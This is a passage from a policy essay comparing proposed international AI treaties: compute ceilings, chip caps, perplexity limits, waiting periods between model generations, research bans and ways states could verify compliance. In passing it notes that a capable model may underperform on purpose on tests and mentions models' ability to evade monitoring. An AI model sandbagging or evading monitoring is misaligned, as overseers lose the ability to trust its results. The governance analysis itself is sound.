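The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from the coalition's authorities, who would also monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring, and people could keep using existing models. The ceiling is lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling set too high would do enormous harm.

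Stauffacher puts the threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 100 to 1,000 times higher, and uses it for a different purpose. Systems above the threshold would be subject to binding safety obligations, but a run above it would not be illegal in itself.

Apertus, an open model that two Swiss universities released in 2025, shows how far apart the two proposals are. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A new model trained with that much compute would be about six times over the ceiling in the Scher draft, but would need sixteen times more compute to reach the bottom of Stauffacher's range. Stauffacher recommends Apertus as an example for other countries to follow.

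A ceiling also determines what quantity of hardware matters. The chip in the earlier examples performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in a well-run training job. In 100 days it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so reaching a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 29,000 chips.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Time 16 chips would need |
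|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 500 years |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 5,000 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips for a 100-day training run would cost about $9 million at 10²⁴ FLOP and about $900 million at 10²⁶ FLOP. Many universities and mid-sized companies could raise $9 million, but only rich companies and governments could raise $900 million. Enforcing the treaty at the lower ceiling would therefore mean policing far more organizations in far more countries.

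Developers trying to evade a limit would probably start by exploiting the definition of a training run. A developer could train in several stages and report each one separately, or use vast amounts of computing to have one model write the training data for another. The agreement should count every operation that goes into a model, including those used to train any earlier model it builds on and to produce synthetic data. It also has to specify how to count operations on low-precision numbers, since a chip can do more of those per second. Even a careful definition leaves out the computing a finished model uses when it runs, which has brought developers large gains since 2024.

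A fixed ceiling would also weaken even if nobody cheated, because algorithms and data improve. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of size *C* after *t* years achieves what a run of *C* × *g*ᵗ would have achieved at the start. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, which makes *g* a little under 3. With *g* = 3, a model trained at the 10²⁴ ceiling would match today's 3 × 10²⁴ model after one year, a 9 × 10²⁴ model after two, and an 8 × 10²⁵ model after four. It would match a model trained with 100 times the ceiling's compute today after ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2, years. If AI systems speed up research so much that *g* rises to 10, that would take only two years.

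To hold capability constant at *g* = 3, the parties would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year. The Scher draft lets them change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and Stauffacher asks for periodic review. A government that signs either text should expect most revisions to lower the limits, so it would be agreeing to give up more freedom later, by an amount nobody can yet state.

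### A cap on chip clusters

The Scher draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. The limit is 16 because, as the table shows, that many chips need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. The limit is much less effective at protecting the lower threshold, since 16 chips perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in one year, twenty times the level at which a run needs approval.

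An evader could link several small groups of chips. Twenty groups of 16, or 320 chips in total, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days if they worked as well together as chips in one building. They would work less well because ordinary internet connections are far slower than data-centre cables, but an evader might compensate with more groups or better methods. Progress in algorithms also weakens this cap. After two years at *g* = 3, one group of 16 chips could do in about 200 days what takes it five years now.

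The 16-chip cluster cap is intrusive because a hospital, bank or physics department may well own more chips than that. Any that do would have to move their chips to a monitored site or accept monitoring on their own premises. Agreeing on how foreigners would do the monitoring would require a separate concession. A treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP could exempt clusters of up to 2,900 chips, which would need about 1,000 days to reach it. A government that wants to keep inspectors out of ordinary computing therefore has a strong interest in a high ceiling, regardless of its views on superintelligence.

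### A threshold for dangerous capabilities

Compute is only a proxy for the capabilities that worry governments, whereas a capability threshold restricts them directly. It might forbid a developer to continue training, or even to keep, a model that passes an agreed test of whether it can carry out AI research without human help or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such a rule still covers the same capabilities when algorithms improve. Stauffacher adds that rivals can negotiate over obligations defined by capability because they apply in the same way to American, Chinese, European and open models.

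A model can be tested only after it is built, and by then someone could steal its weights. A developer that wants a low score can also test without much effort, and a capable model may underperform on purpose. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the US government power to block dangerous models, but expects contested judgement calls under any procedure because the science of risk assessment is immature. These disputes would presumably be worse if Chinese officials were judging an American model.

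Stauffacher proposes pairing compute with demonstrated capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". Regulators identify systemically important banks in a similar way, combining numerical thresholds with judgement about how closely a bank is tied to others. However, a rule that required both conditions would not cover a small but very capable model. And if each new model were only slightly better than the last, none would ever be well beyond the prior state of the art. Drafters could avoid the first problem by requiring either condition, and the second by measuring capability against the state of the art on a fixed date.

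### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability is a minimum score.

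*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for perplexity as a common measure across developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a stated milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands.

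A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked all frontier developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. A treaty would have to settle all three. Their proposal does offer drafters a single number that two hostile governments could both calculate, given the same test text and access to the model.

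Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but named three drawbacks. The first is that perplexity does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, especially in reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for solving problems and writing working code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

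How much a cap on pretraining would slow AI progress depends on how fast models improve when pretraining stands still. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, examines open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had equal perplexity. Their capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On those figures, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed American models. The data also come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining as well. Under a cap, they would put all their effort into the later stages, so the remaining pace could easily be faster.

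Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can worsen its score with almost no effort and without weakening the model. In a crude version, which takes one line of code, the developer adds a meaningless token to the vocabulary, gives it half of the probability at every step, and ignores it when the model is in use. Every correct prediction then gets half its former probability, so the perplexity doubles, but users notice nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with a model that has infinite perplexity because it never produces the letter Z. A competent auditor would catch tricks like these. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a training objective other than predicting the next one, because it may be unclear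 whether they count as cheating.

Kaplan also fears that limiting only pretraining would push developers further into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make models act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If that is right, the limit could make the systems it covers more dangerous.

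Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would fix the measure's main defect but bring back the disputes over testing that perplexity avoids. Larsen and colleagues support the measure even without these additions, provided a reasonable outsider does the judging, because developers could amend a flawed standard later. This argument is more convincing for a voluntary standard among companies than for a treaty, where each amendment may need the consent of a government that benefits from the flaw.

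### A waiting period between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called in September for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined American legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better AI models. In the passage that Lifland quotes, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. This would restrict how developers use a new model, but leave them free to make it as capable as they can.

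A fixed wait before each new AI model can be used to develop the next would slow research proportionally more as research became faster. Suppose a model could design and train its successor in 30 days. Without a wait, that cycle could repeat about twelve times a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to about four times a year and give people time to study each model before it had any influence on the next.

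A waiting period before new models enter service would currently slow AI development only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might automate its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these figures come from the same family of forecasting models, so their agreement is little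 extra evidence that they are right, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

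A pseudonymous researcher, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has worked out many of the details a drafter needs. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, and the filing starts the clock. Until the time is up the developer may use the model only for safety testing, although it may go on training it. A model falls under the rule if it is substantially more capable than the last one that completed its wait, so a developer cannot escape by improving in small steps. An auditor may release a named model early to deal with an emergency. A treaty version might run as follows:

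*No developer on a party's territory shall use a covered model to improve the capabilities of any other model until 90 days after filing a fingerprint of its weights with the agreed auditor.*

This clause would restrict a state less than any other limit here. The state could train any model it liked, then sell it and give it to its armed forces the same day. It could also resume full speed within hours of leaving the agreement. The obvious way to cheat is to use the new model for forbidden research inside the company's own network and call the work safety testing. Foreign governments would find that much harder to detect than an oversized data centre.

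### A ban on research

If a cap leaves research unrestricted, developers would keep looking for better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues point out that discoveries that developers aren't yet allowed to use can leak, or cause a sudden jump in capabilities when someone breaks the limit or the parties relax it. At *g* = 3, three years of unused discoveries would make the same hardware 27 times as effective when the cap ends. Research also drives much of the progress in AI. Lifland reports that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this probably understates the delay a little.

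The Scher draft therefore restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence, chiefly improvements to the algorithms and software behind frontier training. It also restricts research that would make the agreement impossible to verify, such as work on training a model efficiently across hundreds of small, scattered groups of chips, which would defeat the 16-chip rule. National laws would forbid both kinds of research, and the parties would look for violations through methods such as interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. The restrictions would cover only certain machine-learning research at first but may expand later.

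These restrictions, which Scher and colleagues call narrowly targeted, may be narrow in purpose, but it is hard to see how they could stay narrow in practice. A method that makes models cheaper to run often makes them cheaper to train. Someone studying why a model lies may learn how to make it reason better. Small experiments need only a few chips, and coming up with a good idea needs none, so enforcing the ban strictly would mean monitoring people instead of machines. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that software resembles speech, so regulating it could raise problems under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. US courts could therefore strike down a research ban even after the president had signed it.

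This is also the hardest limit for a state to undo. A halted training run can start again the next week, but scientists who have spent five years in another field, or moved to a country outside the treaty, may not come back.

### What leaders and followers object to

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets during inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The United States would bear most of this burden because it has the lead and the largest investments. Amodei rejects any general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

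The usual reply is that the lead is too short to be worth much. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe probably takes many years of slower progress, which no American lead can provide, and concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. But a government that expects the race to end soon may draw the opposite conclusion, because six months could be decisive and giving them up would look reckless.

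Followers have nearly the reverse complaint, that a limit could fix the present ranking for as long as the treaty lasts. Suppose the leader has already trained a model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower has reached 2 × 10²⁶. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would let the follower catch up, but a ceiling of 10²⁶ that leaves existing models in service would keep the leader ahead while the treaty lasts. The most contested part of a compute treaty may therefore be its rules for existing models. Negotiators could retire the strongest models or let the follower train up to the leader's level before the ceiling applies, but each option favours one side.

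Countries with no frontier developer would lose growth they had hoped to get from better and cheaper foreign models, and some would have to give up AI plans of their own. Stauffacher expects most of them to refuse any binding regime that looks like the countries with the technology "pulling up the ladder behind them", and proposes offering them guaranteed access in return for joining. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP or more would barely restrict what these countries can do now. Their complaint would be justified if the threshold were 10²⁴, because that would prevent the development of another model like Apertus.

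Armed forces on both sides would also resist, because limits on civilian models would restrict military capabilities. A frontier model that writes software for a bank can look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Exempting military programmes would remove that objection, but every government could then legally carry out within them the training runs that the treaty otherwise forbids.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

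On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that capped the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. They agreed to limit the most prized weapons of their time even though some of them were well ahead of others.

| Power | Capital-ship ratio | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
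|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 barred new capital ships that exceeded 35,000 tons or carried guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties agreed to start none for ten years. Tonnage was an imperfect proxy for fighting power, as training compute is now for the capabilities of an AI system, but rivals could estimate it because a battleship spent years under construction in a dockyard.

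Japan's delegation asked for 70% of the American figure and accepted 60%. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that the United States could outbuild Japan so easily that an unlimited race would leave Japan further behind. In return, the Americans and the British promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. A country that is behind can rationally accept a fixed inferior position if it expects to do worse without an agreement. A Chinese government would not have this reason if it expected to catch up in AI or believed it could win with better algorithms.

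The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race in battleships, but the competition moved to other kinds of ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the navies built cruisers of almost exactly that size, and Japan and Italy secretly exceeded it. The treaty did not limit submarines. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to cap cruisers, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 capped them for the three largest navies. The Americans and the Japanese had also turned the hulls of unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the 1922 treaty allowed. Two of the Japanese carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

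A compute cap would probably redirect competition towards better data, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and specialised military models, much as the naval limits redirected it towards cruisers. Negotiators took eight years to extend the limits to those ships, while AI developers might need only months to shift their efforts.

Some Japanese naval officers also continued to resent the bargain. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, another member of the Japanese delegation, thought the ratio humiliating, and by the early 1930s officers who agreed with him dominated the navy. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

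### Weapons without a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues think precedents of this kind offer little hope. They find no clear case in which great powers held back an important military technology without a replacement ready. For such technologies, they find a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, non-proliferation combined with rules on use, in which states that have a weapon keep it and the others promise not to acquire it.

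Several treaties fit the claim. The 1963 test ban treaty banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but the nuclear powers that signed it kept testing underground. In 1972 states renounced biological weapons, but the great powers still had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological programme. The 1987 American–Soviet treaty abolished a class of ground-launched missiles but permitted similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

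The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is harder to classify. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's missiles, and no other device could shoot those missiles down. If the threat of retaliation counts as a substitute, so does almost anything that makes a country feel safer, and no example could refute the claim. The defences of the time also worked badly, and the United States left the treaty in 2002 when it wanted to build a new defence.

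The Washington treaty also fits the claim poorly. Most admirals in 1922 still saw the battleship as the decisive weapon at sea and the carrier as an experiment, so the substitute was not ready when their governments signed. But each power kept a large battle fleet. Similarly, later agreements capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, which had no substitute at all, but left each country with enough to destroy the other.

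The claim therefore holds up fairly well for giving up a capability altogether, and much less well for limiting the amount of it. On that reading, Stauffacher's threshold is within the range of what great powers have accepted before, because it attaches conditions to the largest systems and leaves armies free to use anything smaller. The Scher draft would keep AI below a level that both governments may regard as decisive until someone shows how to build such systems safely, which could take decades. Nothing in the record matches that.

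The record may be a poor guide, however, because those treaties mostly limited weapons that threatened the enemy. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. A government that agreed with them would not want superintelligence, and so would not need a substitute for it. Biological weapons are the closest precedent, since an epidemic can spread back to the attacker. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, largely because his advisers doubted its military value. The Soviet leadership judged the same weapons differently and kept building them for about twenty years.

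## Letting other states check compliance

The Soviet Union could build biological weapons for so long partly because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody a right to inspect. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments grasped its scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. States that limit their own AI development will want better and much earlier evidence of what other states are doing. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might carry on.

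Accepting verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping the agreed rules, is itself a concession. A government that never meant to train above a ceiling loses little by accepting one, but it still has to submit to full inspection. Other states learn where its chips are, how it guards them and perhaps what it does with them, and they keep that knowledge if the treaty collapses. Under *Lotus*, the government has to consent to inspection expressly, and Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that many would rather have no agreement. Relying on each state's own reports would reveal less, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, and a government that was cheating could file a false report.

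### When cheating pays

Let *G* be what a government gains from cheating that nobody notices, *L* what it loses if others find out, and *p* the chance that they do. On average, cheating pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*). With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. With *G* = 90 and the same loss, detection has to exceed 75%. A government that expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive might put *G* at 900. The figure is then about 97%, which no inspectorate could honestly promise.

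The chance of detection, *p*, depends on the weakest part of the scheme, because a cheat will choose whichever part the inspectors do worst. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four parts. They have to confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, check that these have the properties the rules require, account for everything that known data centres do, and make sure there are no hidden ones. If inspectors would catch nine in ten violations at declared sites but only three in ten at hidden ones, *p* is 30%, which is enough when *G* is 10 but far too low when *G* is 90.

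The inequality doesn't account for time, but inspectors must detect a violation before the government gains an advantage from it. With the chips in the earlier examples, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 chips 100 days. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and each visit has a 30% chance of exposing the run. The chance of exposing it within three visits is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A fourth visit would raise this to 76%, enough to deter even a government with *G* = 90, but the model would already exist by then. Host governments will also want to withhold sensitive records until they are out of date. If records arrive 60 days late, inspectors have 40 days left to notice the run and stop it.

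A verification scheme can also work by making cheating less rewarding. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a technical proposal, requires that evasion be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want obstacles that would make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They assume the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion.

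### Declaring and counting chips

A verification scheme begins with a register in which each state lists its AI chips, their owners and their locations. Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips, with buildings secondary. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips, and better methods of distributed training may let scattered sites train a single model together. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, and each company that handled it could record the transfer.

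Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Sales records, intelligence and informants would locate many, but a register would initially miss an unknown number. Satellites and power-grid data might reveal a secret data centre with more than 50,000 chips, but smaller ones could easily pass for ordinary computing facilities.

Next, inspectors confirm the count. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips at one site but has moved a fraction *f* of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, the state would have to divert 29,000 chips, and inspectors who sampled nine chips would have a 95% chance of detecting this. To reach 10²⁴, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, it would have to divert only 290, and inspectors would need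 to sample about 1,000 chips for the same chance of detection. Both sample sizes assume that each chip has an identity nobody can copy.

Between visits, cameras monitor the server racks and joint teams watch the gates. This has good precedent. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

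Some of this could eventually happen remotely. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined government.

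### Finding out what the chips are doing

Counting chips is easier than checking what they are used for. A person standing beside a server cannot tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. The parties therefore have to agree on claims that someone can test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into such claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by a team that builds verification tools, gives examples, such as the claim that certain chips are running a specific model that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data.

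The simplest way to test such claims is to let inspectors read the code. This needs no new technology but exposes more than any other method. Scher and Thiergart describe a general trade-off in which more access can make up for less mature technology.

A less intrusive method restricts the connections between chips. In large training runs, thousands of chips constantly pool their corrections to the model, which takes very fast links. A chip answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones outside, and check the cables by eye and by camera. An isolated pod would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴, so the method suits a high limit on training compute but cannot enforce a low one by itself. It would also hamper legal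 work with images and video, and training methods that need less communication could defeat it.

Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's electricity use, which often differs between training models and running them for users. Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training at a modest loss of efficiency, perhaps 20%. They suggest that inspectors see the code once, while the site runs its normal approved work, and record the pattern of power use. Later readings that departed from this pattern would justify another look at the code.

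The most informative method is to repeat parts of a training run. The operator keeps a detailed log of each run, including copies of the model saved at regular intervals. A verifier reruns a few short stretches and compares the results with the log. The verifier then adds up all the confirmed work to see how much computing remains unexplained, which researchers call compute accounting.

If a site's 100,000 chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, its operator has to account for roughly two-thirds of that total to show that it did not train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations in that time. To rule out a run above 10²⁴, it has to account for 99.7%. Records are rarely that exact, partly because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵ for this reason. An operator that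 falsely claimed to have repeated calculations could therefore hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a twentieth of the higher limit but five times the lower one.

### Protecting secrets during the check

Re-running a rival's training would normally mean seeing its code, data and weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a way to avoid this. While the chips work, equipment at the site makes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the code and data passing through them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the original, but any data substituted later would produce a different fingerprint. The operator then submits the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprint, run the agreed tests and release only the result.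 Inspectors examine and monitor the hardware at both sites.

The fingerprint can come from the AI chips themselves. Some recent chips offer "confidential computing", a mode that keeps data hidden during a calculation and certifies which code processed it. Alternatively, separate devices can tap the network cables and record what the chips send one another. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* develops this option. In its design, computers with no outside connection test a random sample of the recorded traffic, which keeps the cost down.

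Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a claim is true without revealing anything else, might one day make the neutral data centre unnecessary. The researchers Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that, according to recent studies, such proofs are promising but impractical at frontier scale.

Weapons laboratories have built sealed instruments that measure a nuclear warhead and show only a green or red light, but no arms treaty has relied on one yet. Each side has to believe that the light is accurate and that the instrument doesn't reveal secret information. An instrument for checking a data centre that holds very valuable software would raise the same two doubts.

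### Settling a suspicion

Most alarms will be false. Suppose a monitoring system reviews 10,000 computing jobs a year, one of which is illegal, and flags 90% of illegal jobs and 1% of legal ones. It will raise about 100 alarms, of which at most one is real. If a treaty had states treat each alarm as an accusation, it would soon damage relations between states that were complying.

Inquiries should therefore escalate. The host explains the job first, then submits more records to the neutral data centre. If doubts remain, inspectors question staff or visit. Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews in neutral places, with guarantees for the witnesses' safety. Baker and colleagues observe that a guilty state may simply refuse to cooperate, so a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach of procedure, even when nobody can prove the underlying violation. A clause might read:

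*A party shall admit inspectors to any building that another party names within 48 hours of the request. It may cover equipment and withhold records that have no bearing on the request. If it withholds anything else, it shall promptly offer other evidence that settles the question, and failure to do so is a breach of this agreement.*

This clause would expose hidden hardware much more reliably than hidden work. Forty-eight hours is too short to empty a large data centre unnoticed, but more than enough time to stop a computing job and erase the traces. The fingerprints therefore have to exist before suspicion arises.

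### How ready the methods are

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by whether they need little or no access to the suspected state, need its permission, or depend on rules about hardware. Scher and Thiergart rated many of the same methods in November 2024.

| Method | Feasibility | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | High | Under 1 year |
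| Chip register and inspectors to confirm the count | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between pods of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring device beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

Harack and colleagues reach a similar overall conclusion. They think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then, because the devices move around and armed forces guard them closely.

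Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring hardware than Scher and Thiergart. They believe that new functions inside AI chips would take several years to design and spread, but that narrow-purpose devices outside the chips might need only several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a device that sits in a sealed box beside the chip, and another year to manufacture and fit it. Part of the gap arises because the devices differ. Baker and colleagues expect that both kinds of hardware could still be circumvented until much more research is done. Their caution seems right, because a working prototype would need much more development to withstand a hostile intelligence agency.

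Lead times run from when serious work begins, and that work is still at an early stage two years after the ratings in the table. A workshop on it in May 2026 drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey dated 1 December 2026, the blogger David (in Somerville) concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training now would therefore probably mean switching data centres off, and relying on inspectors and satellites, until the tools were ready and the data centres could be switched back on.

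AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by working alongside staff, questioning them and examining equipment, with the help of digital records. It compares evasion to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The argument is persuasive for a large run at a site the inspectors know about, but unlike a controller who can see every runway, inspectors may not know about every site.

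The studies also disagree about how far verification can rely on human sources. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective and consider them critical if states need verification soon. They suggest protecting informants with asylum and with reporting channels that can survive intense surveillance. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement rest on such evidence alone, because it may be unreliable. Baker and colleagues take a middle position, counting whistleblowers and interviews as two of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they were truly independent, all six together would have an 88% chance. The real figure would be lower, because a government that can frighten its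 engineers out of reporting a violation can also coach them for interviews.

Pasechnik's defection shows that one informed person can reveal what satellites have missed, but it came about 15 years too late. A secret AI project might also involve far fewer people than the Soviet programme did, and the company running it could choose them for their loyalty.

These three studies are also not fully independent, because Aaron Scher helped write two of them and Miles Brundage helped write the Oxford report and the one on six layers. The joint US–China paper is valuable partly because it brings in other people. Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they treat as complementary. Inspectors and interviews fall naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and monitored chips and networks under infrastructure.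 Shih and colleagues do not claim that any combination is ready. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends that states start with an incomplete verification system that has the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly when governments decide to. It argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying large AI projects would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed.

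### What chemical and nuclear inspectors may see

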